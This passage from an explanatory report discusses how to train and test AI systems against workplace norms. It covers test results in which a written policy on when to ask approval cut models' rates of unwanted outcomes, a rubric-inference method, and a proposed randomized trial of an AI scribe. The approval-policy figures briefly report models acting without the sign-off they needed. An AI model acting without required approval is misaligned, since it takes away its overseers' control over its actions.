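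Norms that turn out to be local, such as a hospital's preferred abbreviations, are better left to instructions at the time of use, which are easy to change when the hospital's preferences change. OpenAI's workplace tests suggest that such instructions can work. When the models received a written policy on when to ask for approval, Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate was already low and fell from 3.4% to 3.0%.

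### The missing trial

None of these projects trained a model on findings from observation or interviews and then measured the effect in a workplace. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) comes closest on the training side. Its method infers criteria from experts' comments on documents, uses those criteria to predict what the experts would say about a passage, and revises the criteria when the prediction is wrong. The comments were partly synthetic because real ones are rarely public, and the results cover predicted comments, not effects on anyone's work.

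OpenAI comes closest to measuring the effect in use. It reports that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. But that figure comes from automatic monitoring, and the models changed in many ways in that time, so it can't show how much the physicians' criteria contributed.

A direct trial would be fairly simple to design. A company could train two versions of the same AI scribe, one with criteria that clinicians wrote at a desk and the other with the same number of criteria based on fieldwork. It would randomly assign each clinician to one version, time how long they spend on each draft, and have independent reviewers compare the signed notes with the recordings. The reviewers shouldn't know which version produced which note, and the trial should include some clinics the fieldworkers never visited.
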